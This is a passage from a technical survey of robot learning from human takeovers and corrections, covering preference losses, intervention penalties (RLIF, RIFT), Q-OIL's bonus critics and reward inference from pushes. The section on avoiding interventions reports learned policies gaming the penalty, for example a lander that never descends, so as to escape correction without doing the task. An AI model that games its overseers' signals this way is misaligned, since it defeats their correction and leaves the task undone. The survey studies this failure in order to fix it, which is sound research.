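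$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s_i)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s_i)\big).$$

This is DPO's loss without the reference policy. The training objective also includes ordinary cloning of what the driver did during the takeover.

The choice of $L$ involves a trade-off. Suppose a wheelchair is 60 cm from the wall and drifting 5 cm closer with each step when the user steers gently left. If the chair had kept drifting, a gentle left would still be correct two steps later, at 50 cm, but ten steps later, at 10 cm, the chair would scrape the wall despite it. A large $L$ therefore attaches the wrong action to the later points, while a small $L$ leaves out the places near the wall, where the policy most needs guidance if it drifts again.

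Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy $\pi$ can fall short of the human's policy $\pi_h$. With $J$ for expected total reward and a small enough $\beta$,

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi)=O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how much worse the policy fits the pairs than the human's own policy does. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the mismatch between the situations in the pairs and those the policy meets when driving alone, and it shrinks as $L$ grows. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the actions in the copied pairs differ from those the human and agent would have chosen at those points, and it grows with $L$. The formula contains unknown constants, so an engineer can't use it to choose $L$. In the driving simulator, performance was best at $L = 4$, less than half a second ahead, and eventually declined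 at higher values.

With a person supervising, the method reached 76% success after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The best of the other methods reached 46% and used 4,900 human steps. In further tests with a trained network in the driver's place, the full method succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 42% for cloning only the driver's real actions and 36% for cloning the projected corrections without the rejected actions. So copying a correction to places where the driver never made it helped only when the policy also learned which action it should replace. Success fell to 4% when the policy was trained with the preference loss but without cloning.

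All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the researchers assume an expert who always knows and executes the best correction.

### Working backwards from the recovery

A real wheelchair doesn't meet those conditions. Huang and colleagues collected 1,117 takeovers from one user in about five hours of driving, or one every 16 seconds. The user was in control for a total of 0.48 hours, so the average takeover lasted about a second and a half.

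They considered forward projection and rejected it. On a physical chair, a correction arrives late because of the user's reaction time, the delay in the electronics and the chair's momentum. By then the user is steering to get out of trouble, and projecting that steering forward would only give the policy more examples of recovery. The argument is plausible, though their experiments don't test forward projection on the chair.

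The method that replaced it first estimates the path the user was trying to get back to, using a procedure that the researchers derived from ideal paths drawn by hand. Then, for each recorded moment in the four seconds before the takeover, the software draws a smooth curve from the chair's position that joins the estimated path without turning too sharply. This curve becomes the preferred action, and the path that the model predicted at that moment becomes the rejected one. In the corridor example, the moment at 3.0 s had no second command, but would now get a gentle curve to the left that begins while the gap is still 25 cm.

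The researchers use the DPO loss, with the model from before this user's corrections as the reference. Since the model doesn't give a usable probability for an arbitrary curve, they match each curve to the nearest of 64 standard trajectories and compare the probabilities of those trajectories. They also continue to train the model by imitation.

The method assumes that the path the user steered back to is the one they had wanted all along. But a user who swerved around a cyclist may have had no objection to the path over the previous four seconds. The researchers reduce this risk by excluding takeovers at intersections and crosswalks, detours and longer stops. They also corrected for the chair's tendency to drift about 18 cm sideways over three seconds, even when the planned path was right. Takeovers caused by poor execution would teach the model to change plans that were fine, and the correction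 cut their share of all takeovers from 34% to 10%.

On the most prominently reported route, the distance between takeovers rose from 29.2 m to 57.4 m, based on one recorded run of each version. A second run of the new version on that route gave 54.5 m, so the improvement there looks real. On a longer route, the distance rose only from 20.9 m to 21.7 m. Most of the gain on the first route came from fewer corrections to the left, which fell from 38 to 15, while corrections to the right stayed at 12. The training may mainly have reduced the chair's tendency to keep too far right. That is useful to this user, but it doesn't show that the chair had learned their driving style in general.

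The test on 121 held-out takeovers provides more direct evidence for using the constructed pairs. Post-training with the pairs reduced the average error of the predicted path from 17.3 cm to 16.1 cm, while post-training without them increased it to 20.8 cm. Both versions improved slightly on two other measures of error, and the version with the pairs improved more.

### Two actions from the same moment

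Jiang and colleagues record the policy's plan and the operator's actions at the same time, so they don't have to reconstruct either. In their method, Proactive Human-in-the-Loop (PHIL), the policy keeps planning while the operator is in control. Every half second it proposes 30 actions, which cover the next second and a half. The arm doesn't carry them out, but the operator sees the planned motion through a headset, drawn where the gripper would go. The system stores this plan as the rejected sequence $A^-$ and the next 30 actions the arm carries out as the preferred sequence $A^+$. Both start from the same physical position.

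PHIL treats holding the trigger as a rejection of every plan on display and releasing it as acceptance of the latest one, which it then leaves out of the rejected set. This is reasonable if the operator watches the plans closely, but an operator halfway through a delicate grasp may well keep holding the trigger until the grasp is finished, even though the policy's plan has become good. The preferred sequence also isn't always purely human, since the last half second comes from the policy if the operator lets go after one second.

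A diffusion policy, one of the two types that the researchers tested, produces movements by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. It has no convenient formula for the probability of a given sequence, which rules out the usual preference loss. PHIL uses the policy's ordinary training error $\ell(A)$ in its place, since this error is low for sequences that the policy tends to produce. The loss for a pair is

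$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)]\big),$$

and training lowers it by making the operator's sequence easier for the policy to produce than the rejected plan. The full objective adds imitation of the original demonstrations.

The researchers compared PHIL with HG-DAgger on four tasks with a real robot arm: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each condition had five episodes with corrections. The diffusion policy succeeded in 44.0% of runs with HG-DAgger and 70.3% with PHIL, averaged over the tasks and three quantities of demonstrations. X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model tested on three of the tasks, succeeded in 57.8% with HG-DAgger and 76.9% with PHIL. Without corrections, the diffusion policy averaged 30% and X-VLA about 32%.

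But PHIL's operators had the preview and HG-DAgger's did not, so these figures combine the effect of earlier corrections with that of the preference loss. To separate them, the researchers trained the diffusion policy with each method on each kind of correction, using the fewest demonstrations. They also tried a mixture of two early and three late episodes. Average success over the four tasks was:

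| Training method | Late corrections | Early corrections | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (cloning) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| PHIL (preference loss) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Earlier corrections alone improved cloning by only 3 points. With late corrections, adding the preference loss did not help and may have hurt. Combining earlier corrections with the preference loss added 17 points. Each average comes from 100 runs, so chance could explain differences of five or ten points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gain from 40% to 54%, but still a possible one. The researchers also collected only one set of correction episodes per task and type.

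The pattern makes sense given where the pairs begin. Comparing two actions from the same moment helps the policy avoid a mistake only if that moment comes before the mistake. When the operator intervenes late, both sequences start from an already bad position, and the comparison teaches the policy how to recover from it. The headset therefore not only helps the operator but also makes PHIL's pairs start earlier.

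Cloning got its best score from the mixture of early and late interventions, within two points of PHIL's best. Trained on the same recordings, PHIL scored 12%, below the policy's 16% before any corrections, and failed every attempt at the carrot task. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this drop, which may be an accident of training on five episodes. It is still the most troubling result in the table, because operators outside a laboratory step in sometimes early and sometimes late, so an ordinary log would contain a mixture. On this evidence, an engineer with such a log would do better to use cloning than PHIL.

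### Corrections in a large robot model

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, take a more modest view of what corrections can do. They trained a large vision-language-action model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, using a method called RECAP that learns from demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own practice. They don't rely on takeovers alone because an intervention disrupts the task, even expert operators vary in quality, and a takeover is a poor way to improve something as gradual as speed. They use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

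To judge the robot's other actions, RECAP trains a second network to estimate the value $V$ of each situation, in effect minus the number of steps left until the task is done, with a large deduction for runs that fail. Each step has a reward of $-1$. The advantage of an action compares the estimate some $N$ steps later with the estimate now:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1}r_i+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t).$$

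Suppose the robot is 100 steps from finishing an espresso and, ten steps later, only 85 steps away. The advantage is $-10-85+100=5$, so the robot is five steps further ahead than the network expected. If it instead grips the coffee handle badly and is 130 steps away after those ten steps, the advantage is $-40$. In training, each action comes with a short text that labels its advantage positive if it exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The model therefore learns from both good and bad actions, and in use it receives the text for a positive advantage.

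Value estimates offer another way to handle late corrections. A post from Physical Intelligence, which built *π*0.6* (2025), describes a robot that struggles to insert the handle into the espresso machine because it picked the handle up at the wrong angle much earlier. An operator would probably step in at the insertion, where the problem becomes visible. A good value estimate would already have dropped at the grasp, and would mark that action as negative without anyone having to choose a window of $K$ steps or reconstruct a better path. But value estimates have their own bias, because a run that an operator rescues can still count as a success. The estimate may therefore treat a mistake that people reliably fix as little more than a delay.

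The complete method more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on espresso and on the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. These figures cover practice and corrections together, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed. Other researchers have since adapted the approach to a humanoid robot for shops (*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, 2026).

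Amin and colleagues override the value estimate for the operator's own actions and mark all of them as positive. They call this reasonable because they assume that experts always provide good corrections. Participants in the pilot by Teegavarapu and colleagues often did not. Professional operators who know their robot well should do better, but the model will still learn any poor correction they make as a good one.

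## Treating an intervention as a penalty

A wheelchair user with a weak grip may steer badly but still know exactly when the chair is too close to the wall. An engineer who doesn't trust this user's steering can train the agent using only the timing of the takeover. The usual method is an intervention penalty, a negative reward for what the agent did just before the operator stepped in.

### Good enough, bad and corrected

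Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), introduced by Spencer and colleagues in 2020, takes a similar approach without using rewards. It treats any behaviour the operator doesn't interrupt as good enough. The robot therefore only has to learn the boundary of good-enough behaviour, which should take less data than learning the best action in every situation.

A neural network gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a cost $C(s,a)$, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. A threshold $B$ separates good-enough actions from bad ones. Each part of the log gets its own condition and its own loss for violating it:

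| Steps in the log | Condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's steps, except the last few before a takeover | Cost at most $B$ | $\max(0,\,C(s,a)-B)$ |
| The robot's last steps before a takeover | Cost above $B$ | $\max(0,\,B-C(s,a))$ |
| The operator's steps | Operator's action costs less than any other | $\sum_{a'}\max(0,\,C(s,a)-C(s,a'))$ |

Only the third row uses what the operator did. The engineer can also count the first part of the takeover as bad, since it starts from a bad position. In the wheelchair log, "hard left" at 12 cm from the wall would then have a cost above $B$ but below that of "straight", because it is the best option in a place where the chair shouldn't be.

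In tests on a real and a simulated car, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving. Spencer and colleagues point out that the cost, unlike a value in reinforcement learning, doesn't have to agree with the costs of the steps that follow. A bad label therefore affects earlier steps only within the fraction of the run that the engineer chose.

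### Minus one for every takeover

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), from Luo and colleagues, removes the need to choose that fraction. Its reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the operator takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm receives no other reward, so it gets no description of the task. All steps go into the training data, including the operator's own, which normally carry a reward of 0. Training on this mixed data requires an off-policy method, and the researchers used an existing one, RLPD, changing only the reward labels.

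The penalty reaches earlier mistakes through the way reinforcement learning estimates values. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. Suppose the wheelchair makes ten decisions a second and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The last decision before the takeover at 5.0 s gets a value of $-1$ and the one before it $-0.99$. The decision at 3.0 s, where the chair was already drifting, gets about $-0.83$, if drifting there always leads to this takeover and no others follow. If steering slightly left at 3.0 s never leads to a takeover, it has a value of 0, and the policy learns to steer left. This works only if the chair has sometimes steered left there, and if there are enough data for the estimates to travel back over 19 steps.

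In their 2023 experiments, Luo and colleagues first used simulated operators with different levels of skill. The table shows the results with the weakest operators. On the two locomotion tasks, a score of 100 equals a reference expert's performance, while scores on the pen task are success rates in percent.

| Task | Operator's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | Cloning the initial data |
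|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |
| Walking robot | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |

HG-DAgger, which copies the operator's takeovers, did worse than cloning the initial data with no corrections at all. The initial data came from expert runs, so copying a poor operator made the policy worse. RLIF started from the same expert runs, all with a reward of 0, which makes its success with a 15% operator somewhat less surprising. Starting from expert runs may also explain why random interventions, which carry no information about mistakes, still gave 75 on the hopping task, although that figure varied widely between training runs.

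The larger qualification is that these operators decided when to step in using the value-gap model, with a value function that could be much better than their own control. On the walking robot, RLIF's score with the 20% operator fell as the value function got worse, from 103 when it came from data at the 110% level to 67 at the 60% level and 34 at the 10% level. The best results therefore describe an operator who performs the task badly but judges it very well. Some people are like this, but someone who can't do a task at all may also misjudge how well a robot is doing it.

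The researchers then had a person supervise a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. The person took control by touching a 3D mouse, and the step just before each takeover got the penalty. The arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it reached a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Writing a reward for the cloth task by hand would have been difficult, because a program would have to recognise when a crumpled cloth is getting flatter.

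### The performance bound

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of the true task reward under policy $\pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, $\pi_{\text{op}}$ the operator's, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy by whose standards the operator judges the robot, and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that RLIF learns. Then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\tilde\pi)\le \min\{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\;V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{op}})\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

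Here $\delta$ is the threshold from the value-gap model, and $\epsilon$ is the larger of the learned policy's rates of disagreement with $\pi_{\text{op}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only $V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{op}})$ in place of the minimum.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the total can't exceed 100. The best policy scores 100, the operator judges against a policy that scores 95, and the operator's own control scores 40. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the last term is 2.5. RLIF's bound then allows a shortfall of at most 7.5, while DAgger's allows 62.5. But if the operator is tolerant and $\delta$ is 2, the last term alone is 100, the largest possible shortfall, so neither bound is useful.

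The proof needs strong assumptions. The operator must follow the value-gap model in every situation, with a better than even chance of reacting correctly, and must not object to their own policy or the reference policy. Training must also find a policy that maximises the intervention reward. The researchers conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the theorem compares the worst shortfall each bound allows, which may differ from the actual shortfall. They do give a two-action example in which the bounds are tight.

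An operator who watches closely only at dangerous moments violates the first assumption. The bound then does not apply, and training can go wrong in a simple way.

### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

If a user takes the joystick only when the chair comes within 15 cm of a wall, a chair that drives neatly down the corridor never gets a penalty. Neither does one that stands still or turns in circles in the middle. All three have a total reward of 0, the highest possible, so training with this penalty does not favor the first.

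*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this in a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor can only stop the craft, and does so when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by never approaching the ground. In another task, a simulated two-legged runner was supposed to move forward quickly, but RLIF's policy bounced up and down and advanced slowly.

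To describe the problem in general, the researchers represent a policy by how it spends its time. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that it spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability of an intervention there, the policy's overall intervention rate is

$$I(d)=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The set of all achievable $d$ is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, usually in very many dimensions. Since $I$ is a weighted sum, its lowest value occurs at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Pronovost and colleagues call the set of points with the lowest value the minimal-intervention face. This face is one point if the supervisor intervenes at every departure from a single best policy, but it contains many policies if they object to only one action in one situation. An action can also fall outside the face without itself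 triggering an intervention, for example when the chair accelerates towards a wall until it can't stop in time.

The size of the face matters only if some of its policies are bad. The researchers therefore define the informativeness of an operator's interventions through the largest difference in true reward $r^*$ between two policies on the face $D_{\min}$:

$$\sup_{d,d'\in D_{\min}}\;\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r^*(s,a).$$

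Interventions are more informative when this difference is smaller. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step in which the chair makes progress and 0 otherwise. With the user who reacts only to walls, the face includes a policy that always makes progress and one that never does, so the difference is 1, the maximum. If the user also takes over whenever the chair stands still or circles for no reason, the face no longer includes policies that do those things, and the difference shrinks. An engineer can't calculate the difference for a real user, because $r^*$ is what they are trying to learn, but they can ask what a useless robot would have to do to avoid interventions.

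This helps to explain why RLIF did well on the real peg-insertion task. The operator took over when the arm seemed to be performing badly, so they would presumably have corrected an arm that hovered beside the hole. A supervisor who only prevents crashes gives much less information, even if they react perfectly.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues fill the gap with a prior policy $\pi_0$, typically one cloned from demonstrations, which already knows something about the task but performs it badly. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises

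$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's. The weight $\omega$ is small (0.001 in the lander experiments), so avoiding interventions comes first, and closeness to the prior decides among the remaining policies.

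For example, suppose that near the ground the prior gives a 60% chance to descending slowly, 30% to hovering and 10% to descending fast, and that the supervisor always stops a fast descent. If this were the only decision, the solution would be

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}.$$

The probability of a fast descent drops to almost zero. The other two options keep their two-to-one ratio, which gives 67% for descending slowly and 33% for hovering. RLIF's training method slightly favours random behaviour instead of using a prior, so it would give each of them 50%. In this example, the preference for landing over hovering comes entirely from the demonstrations used to build the prior.

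RIFT's ideal solution provably has a lower intervention rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate is already minimal. This does not guarantee better performance on the task. For example, if the prior drives the wheelchair jerkily but the user doesn't intervene, RIFT does not penalize the jerkiness.

When stops depended on how much worse the craft's action was than the best one, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of test flights and RLIF in 62%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RLIF fell to 1% and RIFT stayed at 99%. RIFT also reached 95% when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, against 20% for RLIF. False alarms did more damage because they end the flight, so the policy never gets to practise what comes next. When they were frequent enough to stop 90% of otherwise faultless flights, RIFT still reached 91%. At 99%, it fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF.

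The figures are impressive, but the supervisor in these experiments could only stop the craft, so RLIF had no operator actions to learn from. When Luo and colleagues used RLIF, it also learned from what the operator did during takeovers.

The supervisors were also all simulated, either by a policy trained on the true reward or by hand-written rules. Pronovost and colleagues used simulation because they couldn't control precisely when people step in. This makes sense for testing a theory, but leaves open how informative real people's interventions are.

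#### When the prior doesn't help

A prior that treats all actions alike reduces RIFT to RLIF. A prior trained only to avoid interventions failed less obviously. It landed in nearly half of its flights, but RIFT hardly improved it at any level of informativeness, because it contained no information beyond what the interventions already provided.

Even a useful prior can leave some errors uncorrected. In one version of the lander experiment, the supervisor reacted only to horizontal movement. RIFT mostly learned to land, but in its failures the craft crashed into the ground, an error that this supervisor never penalised. No choice of prior removes this problem, because whenever the minimal-intervention face contains at least two different patterns of behaviour, any rule for picking one will be wrong for some possible task. Any pattern the rule didn't pick must spend a different share of time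 on some action than the pattern it did pick, and some reward favours that difference.

The policy can still learn behaviour that differs from the prior's, however. When the supervisor also stopped descents that an expert would make, RIFT's policies came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and some circled back for a second attempt at landing.

#### A penalty the engineer didn't set

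Anyone implementing these methods has to decide how a stop affects the value estimates. One option is to treat it as the end of the episode, so the value of the last action is just its penalty, $-1$. The other is to treat it as a break in the recording, so the value is $-1+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is what the policy could still have earned from the next state, $s'$.

The first option adds a penalty of its own, though it seems natural because the run does end. Pronovost and colleagues set the intervention penalty to zero and treated stops as endings. The policy should have stayed like the prior, but it learned to avoid stops because a stop cut off all later rewards, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore use the second option. EIL also treats the operator's takeover as an ending, but its cost score doesn't include future rewards, so it shouldn't have this problem.

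### Rewarding the takeover instead

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus to the operator's actions during a takeover instead of penalizing the intervention. The operators in their pilot often corrected the robot poorly, so the researchers don't want the policy to copy every correction. But even a poor correction often moves the robot towards a part of the task worth exploring, and the bonus makes the policy try similar actions. A separate task reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for everything else, then determines whether those actions are good.

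The penalty and the bonus are compatible because they apply to different steps. RLIF penalises the drift towards the wall, while Q-OIL rewards the steering away from it. But ordinary value estimates would also credit the drift with the bonus that follows it.

In the wheelchair example, with invented values, steering gently left at 3.0 s gets the chair to the end of the corridor without help and is worth 0.50. If the chair drifts right instead, the user takes over at 5.0 s for two seconds and the chair arrives later, which is worth 0.45. Suppose each of the user's 20 steps also earns a bonus of 0.025. Once the policy has learned to repeat the user's steering, the value estimate at 5.0 s includes all 20 bonuses, about 0.46 after discounting. Discounted back to 3.0 s, they add about 0.37 to the value of drifting. This raises it to 0.82, above the 0.50 for steering left, so the chair learns to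 head for the wall.

Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, or critics. The task critic leaves out the bonus:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big].$$

The optimistic critic adds the bonus $b$ if the operator chose the action, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{operator acted}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big].$$

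The policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q_{\text{opt}}$ and is also lightly trained to clone the operator's actions. At 5.0 s, "hard left" gets its own bonus of 0.025. At 3.0 s, the value of drifting depends on $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonuses, so it stays at 0.45, below the value of steering left.

In one test, an agent had to find its way to a goal on a 20-by-20 grid with help from an unreliable operator. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the squares the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose towards the goal and the agent reached it. In simulated robot tasks, success with two critics stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while a single critic failed at high bonuses.

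The separation isn't perfect because, as the researchers acknowledge, a neural network that has learned to assign a high value to "hard left" at 12 cm will also tend to do so in similar situations. They also argue that the bonus fades on its own as interventions become rarer. But old takeovers stay in the training data, so their share of the data falls slowly. In one of the experiments below, the operator controlled 18% of all training steps, and the bonus must still have had some influence when training stopped.

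### Q-OIL's results

In the ranking trial with four people and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and HG-DAgger had some success, but RLIF failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. Yet RLIF had a perfect score on the real peg task after 20 minutes. Task length is one likely reason for the difference. The peg episodes had at most 50 steps, whereas the longer simulated task took about 400, so a penalty may have had to propagate back through many more steps to reach the mistake.

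One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than with the other methods they tried, and almost 30% less human effort.

The most useful comparison for judging the bonus comes from two tasks with a two-armed robot. The researchers started from a pretrained vision-language-action model, trained it further on 25 demonstrations per task and then kept it fixed, while a second network learned small adjustments to its movements. They compared Q-OIL with the same kind of training without a bonus:

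| | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack's side pocket, success | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Share of training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, success | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Share of training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both versions learned the first half of each task, such as picking up the bottle. They differed in the second half, where the robot had to stretch the pocket open or pour. Ten trials are too few to be confident about the coffee result. The difference on the bottle task is too large to come from luck in the test trials, though it could depend on how one training run went.

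Q-OIL also depends less on good operators than methods that copy them do. With simulated operators who never failed, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators.

However, unlike RLIF and RIFT, Q-OIL requires a signal that the robot has succeeded. The researchers trained a classifier to detect when the pen was in the bowl. A similar classifier could detect whether a wheelchair has reached the end of a corridor, but not whether its user would have preferred to pass the wall at 30 cm or 60 cm.

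## Inferring the operator's objective from corrections

The wheelchair can keep further from every wall after a single takeover only if it infers which objective would make that takeover sensible and then plans with that objective.

### Choosing from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with a single formula. They treat a correction as a choice from a set of options $C$. Each option $c$ stands for some behaviour of the robot, written $\psi(c)$, and a person with reward function $r$ picks it with probability

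$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

The probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its reward. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the best. With two options and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula adds the fewest assumptions if all one knows is how far people's choices fall short of the best on average. This makes it a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

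The engineer has to decide what the options were:

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the robot | Stop, or do nothing | Staying put for the rest of the task, or finishing the planned path |
| Pushes the robot | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the point the push leads to |
| Stays silent | Stop, or do nothing | The same two as for a stop |

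The options for a stop come from the off-switch game, a simple model of a person who can turn a robot off.

Suppose the wheelchair is about to pass 20 cm from a wall, and its user is equally likely to be relaxed or cautious about walls. Passing is worth 2 to a relaxed user and −1 to a cautious one, while stopping is worth 0 to both. With $\beta=1$, a cautious user stops the chair with probability 0.73 and a relaxed one with probability 0.12. Stopping the chair therefore raises the probability that the user is cautious from 50% to 86%, and letting it pass lowers that probability to 23%.

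Now suppose the user spends half the time looking at their phone and never stops the chair while doing so. A stop still raises the probability to 86%, because both kinds of user are now half as likely to stop the chair. Passing a wall without a stop lowers it only to 40%. If the chair ignores the phone and counts ten walls passed without a stop as ten separate pieces of evidence from an attentive user, it assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the user being relaxed, even if they never looked up.

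What a correction reveals depends as much on the user's options as on their attention. If the user can also steer, a stop suggests that no steering correction would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava, and a simulated person who could redirect the robot or switch it off. In one layout every redirection led through lava, so switching off was the best choice. A learner that took the unused redirections into account became more certain that lava was bad and did better in new layouts. But when the simulated person chose the type of correction at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate drew badly wrong conclusions. Real users may fall between these two cases. For example, a tired wheelchair user might press the stop button simply because it is closer than the joystick.

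### Learning from a push

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A person who thinks the arm is carrying the mug too high can push the arm down. The arm then changes its objective and replans the rest of the task, whereas most robots would return to their planned path.

The objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height and its distance from a laptop. If $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the total of each feature along a path $\xi$, and $\theta$ lists the weights, the path's reward is $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$. The arm knows the features but has to learn the weights. When someone pushes, the software first estimates the path they had in mind, $\xi_h$, by spreading the push smoothly over the planned path $\xi_r$ while keeping both ends fixed. It then updates the weights:

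$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big).$$

A feature's weight goes up if the feature is higher on the corrected path than on the planned one, and down if it is lower. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

The rule follows from the exponential formula after two simplifications. The arm keeps a single best estimate of the weights rather than a probability for every possible set of weights, and it compares the corrected path only with the planned one, leaving out all the other pushes the person could have given. The new weights then maximise

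$$\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2,$$

which is the reward gained by the correction minus a penalty for moving far from the old weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update.

Here is one update with invented numbers and $\alpha=1$. The arm starts out indifferent to height but already knows to stay away from the laptop. Its weight for keeping the path short stays fixed. The person wants the mug lower, but pushes at an angle and also moves it a little towards the laptop:

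| | Height | Distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Path after the push | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Old weight | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| New weight, updating both | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| New weight, updating one | −0.30 | 0.40 |

The correction changes the height weight as the person intended, so the arm will now carry the mug lower. But if the arm updates both weights, it also puts less weight on avoiding the laptop and may pass closer to it for the rest of the task. The person then has to make a second correction to reverse the change they didn't intend.

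The remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most, as in the last row. This assumes that people try to correct one thing at a time, which is plausible for a quick push. The features must also be on comparable scales, since otherwise the units would determine which change is largest. If the angled push had moved the mug further towards the laptop than down, the arm would have updated only the laptop weight, which is worse than updating both.

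### Tests of the push

In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues compared the arm's learning with a simpler method, in which the arm adopts the bent path as its new plan but learns nothing about the objective. In a simulation where the person wanted the mug kept away from a laptop, the learning arm followed the desired path on its own after four corrections. The simpler method changed the path only locally, so the person had to make more corrections and use more force. The learned weights can also carry over within a task, so a robot that someone pushes away from one obstacle will also keep further from the next one.

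Ten people then corrected a real arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Compared with an arm that returned to its original plan, the learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact, and its paths were closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm. They didn't find it any more predictable, though, and one said it sometimes fell into another mode after a hard enough push.

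The comparison was fairly easy, because the other arm couldn't learn at all and the learning arm had only one unknown weight in each task. To measure success, the researchers chose the objectives themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand. The study therefore shows that an arm can recover an objective from people who know exactly what it is. Someone working out their own preference as the mug moves may push less consistently.

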